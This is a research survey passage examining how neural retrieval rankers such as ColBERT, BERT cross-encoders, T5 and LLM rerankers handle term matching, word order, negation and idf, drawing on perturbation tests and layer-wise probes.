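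Tests based on axioms and tests based on measured characteristics both treat the ranker as a single unit. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) notes that earlier axiomatic work covers end-to-end behaviour, and then looks for the individual components that respond to term frequency.

### Term importance in ColBERT

ColBERT allows a closer look at term matching because its score is a sum with one part for each query token. It matches each query token to the document token with the most similar vector:

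$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i\in q}\max_{j\in d}\cos\left(E_{q_i},E_{d_j}\right)$$

where $E_{q_i}$ and $E_{d_j}$ are the vectors of query token *i* and document token *j*. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020), in *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, used this to measure how much each word of a query matters. They deleted the word's part of the sum, ranked the passages again and calculated the correlation between the new ranking and the original one. A correlation close to 1 means that the word hardly mattered. Unlike a comparison of two documents, this intervenes in the ranker's own calculation, so it shows which parts of the sum the ranking depends on.

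Over 400 TREC queries, this correlation was lower (*r* = −0.4) for words with a higher idf, BM25's measure of rarity. ColBERT thus gives rarer words more influence, as BM25 does, though idf accounts for only about 16 per cent of the variation. Some of the effect may come from tokenization, because the model often splits rare words into several tokens, each of which adds to the sum.

The measure can also understate how much a word matters. In the query "the symptoms of shingles", the correlation was 0.88 after deleting "shingles" and 0.93 after deleting "of", a surprisingly small difference. Formal and colleagues found that "of" mostly matched the word "shingles" in the passages. A query token's vector depends on the words around it, so "of" had taken on the meaning of "shingles" and could substitute for it.

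They then compared how much each query word contributed to the score when its best match was the same word and when it was a different word. In "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the difference was 0.11 for "of", 0.64 for "left" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". Across all words, the difference had a correlation of 0.667 with idf, so ColBERT relies on exact matches mainly for rare words. Plain BERT already showed this pattern, and fine-tuning for ranking strengthened it for the rarest words.

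Formal and colleagues propose as an explanation that a rare word's vector hardly changes with its context, while a common word's vector changes a lot. They measured how closely all the vectors of one token point in the same direction, and this correlated with idf at 0.77. They used single tokens, so the splitting of long words cannot be the cause. The best match for a common word is often a different word. In the query "when did family feud come out ?", "come" matched words outside the query 97 per cent of the time, including "released" and "july".

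*An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* (2024) similarly finds that ColBERT and COIL, a related ranker, give more weight to important words and exact matches. COIL does this partly by design, because it matches only identical tokens.

Formal and colleagues had studied ColBERT on MS MARCO passages, the kind of text it was trained on. In *Match Your Words! A Study of Lexical Matching in Neural Information Retrieval* (2022), they asked whether term matching carries over to unfamiliar text. Neural rankers had recently struggled on BEIR, a benchmark of collections they were not trained on, and Formal and colleagues suspected that poor lexical matching was part of the reason. Their measure, which needs no access to a ranker's internals, compares the lexical matching a ranker performs with the matching that would actually help find relevant documents. They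 report that neural rankers do not properly transfer what they learned about term importance to new collections or to words that were rare in training.

BM25 recalculates idf for each collection, so it gives even new words the right weight. If a neural ranker's estimates of word importance fail on unfamiliar words, they probably correlate with idf because the model has learned how much many individual words matter, without learning a general rule that rare words matter more.

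### Hiding the query's words from a cross-encoder

A cross-encoder's score does not break down into one part per word, so researchers have to change the input to test how it matches terms. In *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?*, Rau and Kamps (2022) used a BERT cross-encoder to rerank BM25's top thousand passages for the 2020 TREC queries. In one run, they replaced every passage word that was not in the query with a mask token. In another, they masked only the passage words that were in the query.

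| Ranker and input | nDCG@10 | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, full passage | 49.59 | 67.06 |
| Cross-encoder, full passage | 69.33 | 80.85 |
| Cross-encoder, only the query's words | 31.70 | 44.38 |
| Cross-encoder, everything except the query's words | 49.89 | 65.12 |

The last result is remarkable because the cross-encoder ranked about as well without any exact matches as BM25 did with the full text. Without exact matches, BM25 could only have ranked at random. Rau and Kamps call this soft matching and regard it as the true strength of neural rankers. They also mention that BERT may have filled in the missing words from the context, as it was pretrained to do. If so, part of the soft matching could be exact matching with reconstructed words.

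They concluded from the run with only the query's words that the cross-encoder does not make enough use of exact matches. This conclusion is less convincing, because they did not train the model on masked input, and a passage that consists almost entirely of masks is unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. The two runs also mask very different amounts of text, since query words make up a small part of most passages. And a random order of a thousand candidates would probably score only a few points, so the cross-encoder, at 31.70, was clearly making some use of the exact matches that remained.

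They also compared the cross-encoder's top ten with BM25's ranking and found that 33 per cent of the passages came from BM25's top ten, 41 per cent from ranks 11 to 100, and the rest from lower ranks. Among the highly relevant passages in the cross-encoder's top ten, 60 per cent came from below BM25's top ten, so much of its advantage comes from finding good passages that BM25 had placed too low. But it also raised non-relevant passages, and about three quarters of those in its top ten had been lower in BM25's ranking. Passages that BM25 ranked high seldom ended up near the bottom of the cross-encoder's ranking, which Rau and Kamps took as a sign that exact matching still matters in the cross-encoder's ranking.

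### Rerankers built on large language models

*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) tests whether three large language models used to reorder search candidates behave like lexical matchers that approximate BM25. Each model ranked the same fixed pools of texts on one topic, so differences in retrieval could not affect the comparison. Agreement was measured by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The models' agreement with BM25 ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. If there are no ties, they ordered between about 60 and 70 per cent of pairs the same way as BM25, depending on the model, compared with the 50 per cent expected for unrelated rankings.

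The three models clearly do not rank texts the way BM25 does, but a correlation between whole rankings does not measure how strongly they respond to word counts. All the texts in a pool are on the same topic, so most may contain the query's words about equally often. BM25's order would then depend on small differences that a good ranker could reasonably ignore. The measure-and-match tests, which vary term frequency among texts of equal length and then hold term frequency equal, would show whether these models still respond to word counts about half as strongly as BM25.

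## Tests with altered text and different writing styles

Pairs of real passages can be used to test how a ranker responds to word counts, but not word order, because two real passages almost never contain the same words in a different order. MacAvaney and colleagues therefore automatically altered each judged passage from the 2019 TREC test and compared the ranker's scores for the original and altered versions. For qualities that a program can't easily alter, such as fluency, they used pairs of texts from datasets that other researchers had built for other purposes. As in their term-matching tests, each pair counts as +1, 0 or −1, and the result is the average.

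### Altered passages

Some alterations shuffle all the words in a passage, only its sentences or only its prepositions. Another removes inflections, so that "poses" becomes "pose". Others delete stop words and punctuation or insert common misspellings. The last two rows of the table show the effect of adding text to the end of a passage. A positive number means the ranker gives the altered passage the higher score, and an asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant. ANCE is a dual encoder trained for retrieval.

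| Alteration | BM25 | SBERT | BERT | EPIC | T5-base | T5-large | ColBERT | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled | .00* | −.06 | −.38 | −.76 | −.65 | −.76 | −.76 | −.40 |
| Sentences shuffled | .00* | −.06 | −.13 | −.19 | −.20 | −.14 | −.14 | −.10 |
| Prepositions shuffled | +.01 | −.02 | −.01 | −.11 | −.28 | −.31 | −.18 | −.24 |
| Inflections removed | .00 | +.05 | −.04 | −.25 | −.42 | −.44 | −.38 | −.31 |
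| Stop words and punctuation removed | .00* | −.23 | +.18 | −.78 | −.74 | −.80 | −.68 | −.59 |
| Misspellings inserted | −.23 | +.07* | −.09 | −.50 | −.37 | −.27 | −.42 | −.20 |
| Generated queries added | +.34 | +.33 | −.22 | −.63 | −.54 | −.60 | −.50 | −.47 |
| Non-relevant sentence added | −.03 | +.34 | +.26 | +.11 | +.33 | +.27 | +.33 | +.39 |

BM25 hardly reacts to the first five alterations, as expected, because it ignores word order and search software normally strips stop words and word endings before applying it. The neural models trained for ranking all react to shuffled words, but much less to shuffled sentences. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that sentence order has an effect because the models may be sensitive to how a text develops, or may favour passages with the answer near the start.

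BERT and EPIC start from the same pretrained model, yet their results for deleted stop words have opposite signs, partly by chance. When MacAvaney and colleagues trained BERT five times, its result for this alteration ranged from −.33 to +.31. Across all the alterations, the standard deviation between training runs averaged about .11 for BERT and .17 for EPIC. A gap of .1 or .2 between two rankers in this table is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

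They also concluded that BM25 and similar models handle misspellings better than the trained neural rankers, with ANCE on the TREC passages as the only exception. But their table shows that BERT is an exception there too, with a change of −.09 compared with −.23 for BM25. On ANTIQUE, their other dataset, the conclusion holds for all six trained neural rankers.

### Why relevant text can lower a score and irrelevant text can raise it

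MacAvaney and colleagues tested the effect of adding relevant text by appending four queries to each passage. The queries came from DocT5Query, a model that generates queries a passage might answer. BM25 benefits from these queries because they may well contain the searcher's words. But all six neural models trained for ranking scored the expanded passage lower more often than higher.

The rankers may be reacting to the unnatural form of the text, because an ordinary web passage doesn't end in a string of four questions. The table gives this some support, since the rankers that react most strongly to the added questions also react most strongly to deleted stop words. From the smallest loss to the largest, the order for the added questions is BERT, ANCE, ColBERT, T5-base, T5-large, EPIC. The order for deleted stop words is the same, except that the last two change places. However, the thresholds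 could produce the same pattern. A ranker whose top ten scores lie close together gets a low threshold, so almost any alteration counts as an effect.

To test irrelevant text, MacAvaney and colleagues added a sentence from a passage that assessors had graded as not relevant. All the neural rankers gave passages higher scores with the added sentence, even when the passages were already relevant. In the first version of the paper, which reports relevant passages separately, the results for these were +.13 for BERT, +.34 for EPIC, +.27 for T5 and −.18 for BM25. MacAvaney and colleagues warn that website owners could exploit this by padding their pages.

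They doubt that length alone explains the increase, because their other tests had found almost no preference for longer passages. That finding holds for the TREC passages but not for ANTIQUE. The first row below shows how length affects each ranker on ANTIQUE when two passages have the same relevance grade, and the second shows the effect of the added sentence.

| ANTIQUE | BERT | T5-base | T5-large | ColBERT | EPIC | ANCE |
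|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer passage | −.07 | +.12 | +.17 | +.17 | +.22 | +.23 |
| Non-relevant sentence added | +.08 | +.28 | +.30 | +.34 | +.47 | +.41 |

The more a ranker favours long passages in general, the more it tends to favour the added sentence. Length could therefore explain much of the effect on this dataset.

The added sentences may also have been more relevant than intended. A document's BM25 score can only rise if the added text contains a query word. On ANTIQUE, BM25 scored +.25 in this test, so at least a quarter of the added sentences must have contained one. The neural rankers may have responded to the same words. Repeating the test with sentences that share no words with the query would show how much of the effect remains.

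### The query as a document

In the first version of their paper, MacAvaney and colleagues also replaced each passage with the query. Repeating a question doesn't help the person who asked it, but an exact match may be the right result for someone who types the name of a website.

| Passages replaced | BM25 | BERT | EPIC | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant or only on topic | +.99 | +.99 | +.55 | +.82 |
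| Relevant or highly relevant | +.99 | +.96 | +.08 | +.27 |

BERT almost always scores the bare query above a passage that answers it. This suggests that phrasing text as a question does not by itself lower BERT's score, so the drop from the generated queries must depend on something more specific, perhaps the mixture of prose and questions.

EPIC's average of +.08 is near zero because positive and negative differences mostly cancel out. EPIC scored the query clearly higher than the relevant passage in 1,321 of 2,501 cases and clearly lower in 1,129, with only 51 neutral. MacAvaney and colleagues leave open why EPIC and T5 behave differently from the other models.

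### Does word order matter?

Shuffling the words lowers the scores of every trained neural ranker in the tests above. Yet Rau and Kamps (2022), in *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*, concluded that syntax does not play a critical role in how well a BERT cross-encoder ranks. In the study by Fan and colleagues, fine-tuning for ranking changed the score of the word-scramble probe by only about 1 per cent or less. These results can all be true, although they seem to conflict.

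Rau and Kamps shuffled the tokens of the query and the passage separately. In some runs they shuffled only the test data, and in others they also fine-tuned the ranker on shuffled text. They then built a version of BERT without position vectors, so it had no information about token order. The table gives nDCG@10 on the 2020 TREC passage test and on Robust04, whose documents were not in the training data of any of these rankers. BM25 scored 47.96 on the TREC test.

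| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | TREC 2020 | Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | Natural text | 68.95 | 44.27 |
| Natural text | Shuffled text | 51.78 | 36.66 |
| Shuffled text | Shuffled text | 66.71 | 43.65 |
| Shuffled text | Natural text | 65.33 | 45.61 |
| Text without positions | Text without positions | 66.34 | 46.22 |

A ranker fine-tuned on text in its normal order loses 17 points on the TREC test, and most of its lead over BM25, when the text is shuffled. A ranker fine-tuned on shuffled text loses only about 2 points. The results were similar when Rau and Kamps sorted the tokens by their number in BERT's vocabulary instead of shuffling them (scores of 52.36 without retraining and 67.05 with it).

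So about 15 of the 17 points are lost because the text is unlike anything in the ranker's training, rather than because word order itself is missing. The same may apply to other alterations, such as deleting stop words. MacAvaney and colleagues did not retrain their rankers on altered text, so we can't tell how much of a loss comes from the missing information and how much from the unfamiliar input.

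The pair test and nDCG also measure different things. A pair test compares a shuffled passage with its own original, while nDCG depends on how the shuffled passages compare with one another. Here are three invented passages and two ways in which shuffling might change their scores, with a threshold of 0.2:

| Passage | Natural text | Shuffled, equal losses | Shuffled, unequal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
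| Highly relevant | 9.0 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Relevant | 8.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Not relevant | 7.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 |

Every passage loses more than 0.2 in both cases, so the pair test gives −1.00 for both, even though the ranking stays the same in the case with equal losses and is reversed in the case with unequal losses. The real BERT ranker probably lies between the two. In the first version of MacAvaney and colleagues' paper, shuffling the words gave −.66 for relevant passages and −.28 for the rest. If relevant passages lose more, the gap between them and the others narrows and some passages change places, which fits the moderate result of 51.78.

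The retrained rankers show that a model can rank MS MARCO passages almost as well without word order. This is a finding about the task as much as about BERT, since most web search questions probably don't depend on distinctions like the one between flights from Leeds to York and flights from York to Leeds, and the few that do would hardly change an average over queries. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary ranker ignores word order. Rau and Kamps found that the retrained models, despite their similar results, compute different representations from the ordinary ranker, particularly in the later layers.

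The word-scramble probe also shows that at least one layer of the ranker encodes about as much about word order as plain BERT did. The ranker can therefore encode word order and react when it is destroyed, even though models in its family could do without it.

It is less clear whether training for ranking makes a model more or less sensitive to word order. Rau and Kamps compared the vectors at the CLS marker for natural and sorted text, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.44 in plain BERT, 0.54 in the ordinary ranker and 0.97 in the ranker trained on sorted text. Training for ordinary ranking therefore seems to have made the model somewhat less sensitive. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest the opposite, because SBERT, which had no training for ranking, reacts much less to shuffled words than the trained rankers do. But SBERT was trained on sentence similarity,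 which may have reduced its sensitivity, so plain BERT is the better baseline.

Rau and Kamps also fine-tuned BERT on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and reported that sorting the words hardly changed the average score (78.2 with natural text and 78.1 with sorted text). But accuracy fell from 91.6 to 85.6 for the sentiment of film reviews and from 84.2 to 79.6 on MNLI, a large entailment dataset. A rise from 43.6 to 56.3 on another task, WNLI, offset these losses in the average. WNLI has only two possible answers, so the model with natural text had done worse than random guessing. Word order seems to matter more for some of these tasks than for ranking web passages.

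### Pairs from other datasets

Style is hard to change automatically without changing the meaning, so MacAvaney and colleagues used texts that people had already rewritten. For fluency, they paired sentences from English tests with corrections by fluent speakers. For formality, they paired answers from Yahoo's question-and-answer site with versions that annotators had made more or less formal. Other pairs came from simplified Wikipedia sentences, Wikipedia edits that removed bias, and news articles with summaries.

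Most of these datasets have no queries. For fluency, simplicity and neutrality, MacAvaney and colleagues used as the query a random noun phrase that occurs in both texts, such as "the old chair", so that it is relevant to both. They discarded pairs without such a phrase. They used the original Yahoo question for the formality pairs and the headline for the news articles.

The test for factual correctness used questions and passages from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, and replaced the correct answer in each passage with another name of the same type and length. If the answer was a city, the false version might name a different city. A positive number in the table means that the model gave a higher score to the text with the quality in the first column.

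| Quality | BM25 | SBERT | BERT | EPIC | T5-base | T5-large | ColBERT | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | +.03 | .00* | +.10 | +.22 | +.14 | +.07 | +.24 | +.17 |
| Formal | −.03 | −.15 | −.05 | +.16 | +.01* | +.15 | −.07 | +.05* |
| Simple | +.13 | +.07 | −.03* | −.01* | −.08 | −.13 | +.01 | −.03* |
| Neutral | +.31 | +.11 | +.11 | +.07 | .00 | +.03 | +.13 | .00 |
| Summary (BBC) | +.66 | +.58 | +.49 | +.18 | −.09 | +.07 | +.33 | +.47 |
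| Summary (CNN) | +.37 | +.02* | +.16 | −.72 | −.58 | −.54 | −.33 | −.28 |
| Summary (Daily Mail) | −.01* | −.37 | −.26 | −.93 | −.63 | −.58 | −.71 | −.56 |
| Correct person | .00* | −.02 | −.02* | −.07 | +.10 | +.14 | +.04 | +.04 |
| Correct country or city | .00* | +.02 | +.09 | .00 | +.27 | +.30 | +.22 | +.12 |
| Correct organisation | +.01 | +.01 | +.07 | −.01 | +.33 | +.38 | +.19 | +.13 |

All six trained neural rankers score fluent text higher, so part of the drop in score from shuffling words may come from lost fluency. The effect of fluency is much smaller than that of shuffling, perhaps because the corrections are often minor. BM25 scores neutral and simplified text higher, probably because these edits tend to shorten a sentence.

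When two passages differ only in whether they give the correct answer to a factual question, T5 and ColBERT usually rank the one with the correct answer higher. MacAvaney and colleagues infer that these models learned some facts about the world, probably in pretraining, and use them to rank. BERT hardly shows this preference, although ColBERT started from the same pretrained model.

But Word Mover's Distance, a much simpler method, also passes the test. It compares the fixed vectors of the words in two texts and has no training for ranking, yet it scored +.16 for people, +.22 for countries and cities, and +.34 for organisations, close to T5-large. For a question about the Eiffel Tower, the vector for "Paris" is presumably closer than the vector for "Madrid" to those of the question's words, because "Paris" occurs with them more often. A ranker can therefore favour correct answers through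 word associations alone. T5 may have knowledge beyond these associations, but the test can't show whether it does. More generally, a ranker may react to a change in the text without having the ability a person would use to notice it.

The summary tests are also hard to interpret because their results are inconsistent. The same ranker can favour the summaries from one news site and the full articles from another, and MacAvaney and colleagues leave most of these differences to future research. BERT's result for CNN ranged from −.42 to +.15 with different random seeds, and EPIC's changed from +.45 in the first version of the paper to −.72 in the published version. We can therefore learn little from a single trained copy of a ranker about whether its design favours short texts.

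MacAvaney and colleagues also measured how often two paraphrases of the same news sentence get clearly different scores. They did in 82 per cent of pairs for BERT, 91 per cent for T5-base and 94 per cent for SBERT. A low threshold for what counts as a clear difference may inflate these figures. When the researchers varied the threshold, the scores drifted in some tests, including this one.

### Short, early and literal matches

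*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) applies paired comparisons to dense retrievers, which are dual encoders that search a whole collection. For each query, it subtracts the model's score for one document from its score for another. It controls the structure of the documents and the position of the relevant fact to test several biases separately and together. The paper finds that preferences for short documents, early positions and literal matches with the query can outweigh the evidence that answers the question.

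This tests position more directly than shuffling the sentences, which moves the answer but also breaks up the text around it. ANCE's small loss from shuffled sentences (−.10) could reflect a preference for early answers or for coherent text.

Averaging token vectors tends to make a dual encoder favour short documents. Suppose the query's vector is (1, 0), ten tokens that answer the query each have the vector (1, 0), and all other tokens have the vector (0, 1). A document with only those ten tokens has an average of (1, 0) and a score of 1. Adding 30 other tokens changes the average to (0.25, 0.75) and lowers the score to 0.25, although the document still contains the answer. Real token vectors depend on their context, so the dilution will be less extreme.

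The preference for short text is probably not universal. ANCE, also a dense retriever, gave higher scores to longer passages on ANTIQUE and to the full articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The preference may depend on whether the additional text is relevant to the query. Most of a news article relates to its headline, whereas much of an ordinary document may be unrelated to a narrow factual question.

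### Negation

If a ranker scores one of two documents higher whatever the query, a pair test with a single query will count this as a response to the query. This weakness affects all the results above. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) avoided it by using two queries for each pair of documents.

Weller and colleagues started from 2,556 pairs of paragraphs that differ in a negation. In one paragraph, for example, cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", while in the other paragraph of the pair it did so throughout North America. For each paragraph, paid annotators then wrote a query that only that paragraph could answer. In a pilot, the annotators tended to copy words that occurred in only one of the two paragraphs, so the researchers banned such words from the queries.

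A pair counts as correct only if the ranker puts the right paragraph first for both queries. Random guessing gets both right ½ × ½, or 25 per cent, of the time. A ranker that ignores the negation will usually put the same paragraph first both times and score close to zero, so a score below 25 per cent does not show that the ranker misread the negation.

| Ranker | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF, a word-count formula | 2 |
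| Nine dual encoders | 6.8 to 11.1 |
| ColBERT, second and first versions | 13.0 and 19.7 |
| T5 cross-encoder, 61 million parameters | 27.7 |
| T5 cross-encoder, 223 million parameters | 34.9 |
| T5 cross-encoder, 737 million parameters | 45.8 |
| T5 cross-encoder, 2.85 billion parameters | 50.6 |

The three people who tried ten of the pairs got all of them right, a small sample that suggests the task is easy for humans. Among the models, cross-encoders did best, and larger cross-encoders did better than smaller ones. Cross-encoders trained to judge entailment generally did better than those trained on MS MARCO, which Weller and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of negation in MS MARCO.

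They report that dual encoders produce almost identical vectors for the two paragraphs. This alone would not prevent a correct result. If the paragraphs have the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ and the queries have $u_1$ and $u_2$, the pair is correct when

$$u_1\cdot(v_1-v_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad u_2\cdot(v_1-v_2)<0$$

Only the direction of $v_1-v_2$ matters here, not its size, because the two query vectors must have dot products of opposite sign with it. But most of the paired queries differ in only two to five words, so their vectors are probably close together, and in that case both products usually have the same sign. A cross-encoder doesn't face this restriction, because it can compare the wording of the query directly with the negation in the paragraph. Weller and colleagues found that ColBERT's token matching ignores the negation words.

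Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and added newer rankers. Listwise rerankers, which are large language models that receive a list of documents and put it in order, did best. They included GPT-4o and o3-mini as well as smaller open models. As a group, they improved on the earlier approaches by 20 per cent but still did worse than humans. Some newer dual encoders and cross-encoders also did better than older ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap between rankers and humans may have narrowed since.

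Listwise rerankers may have an advantage in this test because they process both paragraphs together, whereas a cross-encoder scores each one separately. The paragraphs are nearly identical except for the negation, so it stands out when they are compared. In a real search, a listwise reranker would seldom receive two versions of the same paragraph together, so it might miss a negation that it detects here.

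Van den Elsen and colleagues also object that the share of correct pairs does not seem to correlate with ordinary measures of ranking quality such as nDCG. *Preference Is Not Position* (2026) tests rerankers on NevIR in fixed pools of candidates, which brings the evaluation closer to real search.

Fine-tuning on NevIR improves rankers' results on it, but they may only learn how this dataset expresses negation. To check this, van den Elsen and colleagues used a second dataset, ExcluIR, whose queries exclude something, as in "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?". They fine-tuned rankers on one dataset and tested them on the other. Only the cross-encoder's gains transferred. The listwise rerankers scored higher before fine-tuning but learned no better from it than the other types did.

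## Probes at every layer

Wallat and colleagues probed BERT rankers layer by layer in a 2023 study, and others have since examined every layer of rankers built on much larger language models.

### Four abilities in a BERT ranker

Wallat and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT on MS MARCO passages and another on the longer MS MARCO documents. They compared both with untuned BERT and with random vectors. The two-layer probe received a learned weighted average of all the token vectors at a given layer. The researchers automatically labelled 60,000 query–passage pairs for four tasks.

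| Task | Source of the labels | Encoded best at | Rankers compared with untuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | the pair's BM25 score, in ten bins | layers 5 and 6 | easier to extract from the passage ranker |
| Semantic similarity | cosine between the two texts' average GloVe vectors (an older set of fixed word vectors) | layer 4 | slightly easier to extract |
| Named entities | name-tagging software | middle layers | no better |
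| Coreference | software that links mentions of one thing, such as "trump" in a query and "the former president" in a passage | middle layers | better |

On the BM25 task, accuracy differed only slightly between untuned BERT and the two rankers, but compression was markedly higher for the passage ranker. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the BM25 score easier to extract without making it much more predictable. The passage ranker also combined accuracy and compression better than the document ranker on all four tasks, perhaps because the probing texts were passages.

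The BM25 results improve up to layer 5 or 6, decline slowly until layer 11 and drop sharply at layer 12. The rise probably comes from attention. In the lowest layers, a token's vector mostly describes its own word, so the probe would have to work out for itself which words the two texts share. Attention can add to the vector for "chair" in the query a sign that "chair" also occurs in the passage, and after a few layers a small probe can extract much of the total. (Some of the accuracy may come from the query's length and the rarity of its words instead of the match.)

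Researchers who probed only layer 12 would have missed most of this. They would have measured BM25 just after the sharp drop and might have concluded that a ranker hardly encodes lexical matching. Yet Fan and colleagues found that each of their fine-tuned rankers performed best with its last layer. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the upper layers combine simpler abilities into something more specific to the task.

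The sharp drop at layer 12 may also occur because the score depends only on the CLS vector. Fine-tuning therefore does not train layer 12 to keep information in the other tokens' vectors, which the probe also used. This cannot explain the slow decline up to layer 11, because layer 12 computes the CLS vector from all of layer 11's token vectors. Probing only the CLS vector at every layer would show how much of the drop occurs in the vector used for scoring.

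### Training a ranker on the probing tasks

Wallat and colleagues then used the layer profiles to train new rankers. Each of these learned to rank from its last layer and, at the same time, to do one of the probing tasks from a layer that the researchers chose. Every extra task had a million labelled pairs, about as many as the ranking task. To balance the tasks, the researchers divided each example's loss by the logarithm of the number of classes *k*:

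$$L=\frac{\text{cross-entropy}}{\log k}$$

A uniform guess then scores exactly 1, whether the task has two classes or ten. The table gives nDCG@10 on the TREC 2019 and 2020 passage tests.

| Extra task | Layer | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | .678 | .674 |
| BM25 | 5 | .682 | .680 |
| BM25 | 6 | .690 | .689 |
| BM25 | 12 | .659 | .668 |
| Named entities | 4 | .685 | .705 |
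| Named entities | 5 | .680 | .679 |
| Named entities | 12 | .688 | .691 |
| Semantic similarity | 1 | .682 | .687 |
| Semantic similarity | 4 | .682 | .677 |
| Semantic similarity | 12 | .669 | .683 |

BM25 helped a little at layers 5 and 6, where the probes had found it most easily, and made results worse at layer 12. The three layers ranked in the same order on both tests, which makes the pattern somewhat more believable. But the gains are small, and the researchers counted results as significant at *p* < 0.1, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. None of the nDCG@10 gains for 2019 met even that threshold. For 2020, only the gain from named entities at layer 4 did (*p* < 0.05).

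With two other measures included, the full table has 54 comparisons with the baseline, and ten of them pass one of the two thresholds. If the extra tasks had no effect, up to about five would still be expected to pass at 0.1 by chance. The extra tasks probably have some effect, but it's hard to say which individual gains are real. The effect of BM25 was a little clearer when the ranker learned from pairs of relevant and non-relevant passages instead of single passages. With BM25 at layer 5, nDCG@20 rose from .652 to .673 (*p* < 0.1).

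For the other two tasks, the probes poorly predicted which layer would work best. Named entities helped at layers 4 and 12 but hardly at layer 5. Similarity did no better at layer 4, where it was easiest to extract, than at layer 1. Even for BM25, the researchers tried no layer below 5 or between 6 and 12, so perhaps any layer well below the top would have worked.

The extra task on named entities gave the largest gain, although probing had shown that rankers encode them no better than untuned BERT. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the task helped because it restored something that training for ranking had neglected. Fan and colleagues had taken such gains as a sign that the ability mattered to the ranker. A gain alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

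### The conflict over named entities

Wallat and colleagues also write that their result on named entities confirms the earlier study, but it does not for the most comparable ranker. Both rankers of 2023 were trained on MS MARCO, as was one of the three that Fan and colleagues tested. That ranker got significantly better at named entities, from 80.10 to 80.95, and only the other two got worse.

The two studies may not contradict each other. The 2023 paper reports that the rankers spot names no better than untuned BERT, which is a weaker claim than that they got worse. The comparisons also differ, because Fan and colleagues used only the best layer of each model, while the later study shows every layer. If a ranker encoded names slightly better than BERT at layer 3 and slightly worse from layer 6 on, comparing the best layers would show a gain, even though most layers would show a loss.

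The probes also used different texts and labels. The 2021 probes used CoNLL 2003, a standard dataset of news text with names marked by hand, while the 2023 probes used queries and web passages labelled by software. Search queries are short and often lack capitals, so the software probably made more mistakes on them. A gain of 0.85 points is small enough that a second training run might have reversed it. Running both sets of probes on the same ranker would resolve most of this uncertainty.

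The training experiments agree with each other more than the probes do. Training on named entities helped the MS MARCO ranker of 2021, and it was the most helpful extra task in 2023. MS MARCO rankers seem to benefit from additional training on named entities, regardless of what probes find beforehand.

### Inverse document frequency in BERT

BERT processes only one input at a time and never computes a statistic over a whole collection, so it isn't obvious that it should encode idf, the part of BM25 that measures a word's rarity. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT*, tested this with a linear probe for each layer. The probe had to predict the idf of every token in a query from that token's vector:

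$$\widehat{\mathrm{idf}}(x_i)=w^{(\ell)}\cdot z_i^{(\ell)}+b^{(\ell)}$$

where $z_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector of token *i* at layer $\ell$. They calculated the true values from 3.2 million MS MARCO documents and measured the correlation between true and predicted values within each query. This avoids the shortcut in BM25 probing, since differences between queries don't count.

A probe for idf already reached a correlation of 0.970 on BERT's input vectors, before any layer had processed them. It reached 0.948 on GloVe vectors, 0.783 on the older Word2Vec vectors and 0.036 on random vectors. The random vectors are a control, because a probe that could memorise each token's idf would have done well on them too. The table continues with the layers and includes two versions of ColBERT, trained in different ways. One was trained with prefix-tuning, the lighter method, which learns extra vectors for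 the layers to attend to.

| Layer | Untuned BERT | ColBERT, fine-tuned | ColBERT, prefix-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .962 | .962 | .965 |
| 4 | .945 | .953 | .954 |
| 8 | .900 | .920 | .934 |
| 12 | .802 | .823 | .895 |

The correlation for idf falls at every step in all three models, while BM25 becomes easier to extract up to the middle of the network. A word's idf depends only on the word itself, so it is easiest to extract where the vector still describes little else. BM25 depends on both texts, which the model needs several layers to combine. Training for ranking slows the loss of idf, most clearly in the prefix-tuned model.

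These correlations overstate how precisely the probes recover idf, because a query typically mixes a few very common words with a few rarer ones. Suppose the words of "what is a flail chest" have invented idf values of 3, 1, 0.5, 12 and 7. A probe that gives one low value to "what", "is" and "a", and one high value to "flail" and "chest", reaches a correlation of 0.91 without distinguishing "flail" from "chest". That is higher than any of the figures for layer 12, so by the last layer the vectors might do little more than separate function words from content words.

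Choi and colleagues also examined attention in the last layer. Each layer of BERT-base has twelve attention heads, which each weight the tokens separately. In untuned BERT, the weights that the CLS marker gives to the query's tokens are mostly negatively correlated with idf, and the highest correlation for any head is 0.078. In fine-tuned ColBERT, two heads reach 0.440 and 0.513, so they give more weight to rarer words. Most of the other heads give even more weight to common words than before fine-tuning. But the marker is only one of the tokens that ColBERT matches, so these two heads can directly affect only a small part of its score.

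They tried to use the finding to improve the ranker, for example with a training penalty that made the upper layers preserve idf. None of their methods improved the ranking. They suggest that BERT may already have enough information about idf. The word deletions by Formal and colleagues remain the better evidence that ColBERT uses idf.

### Ranking features in RankLlama

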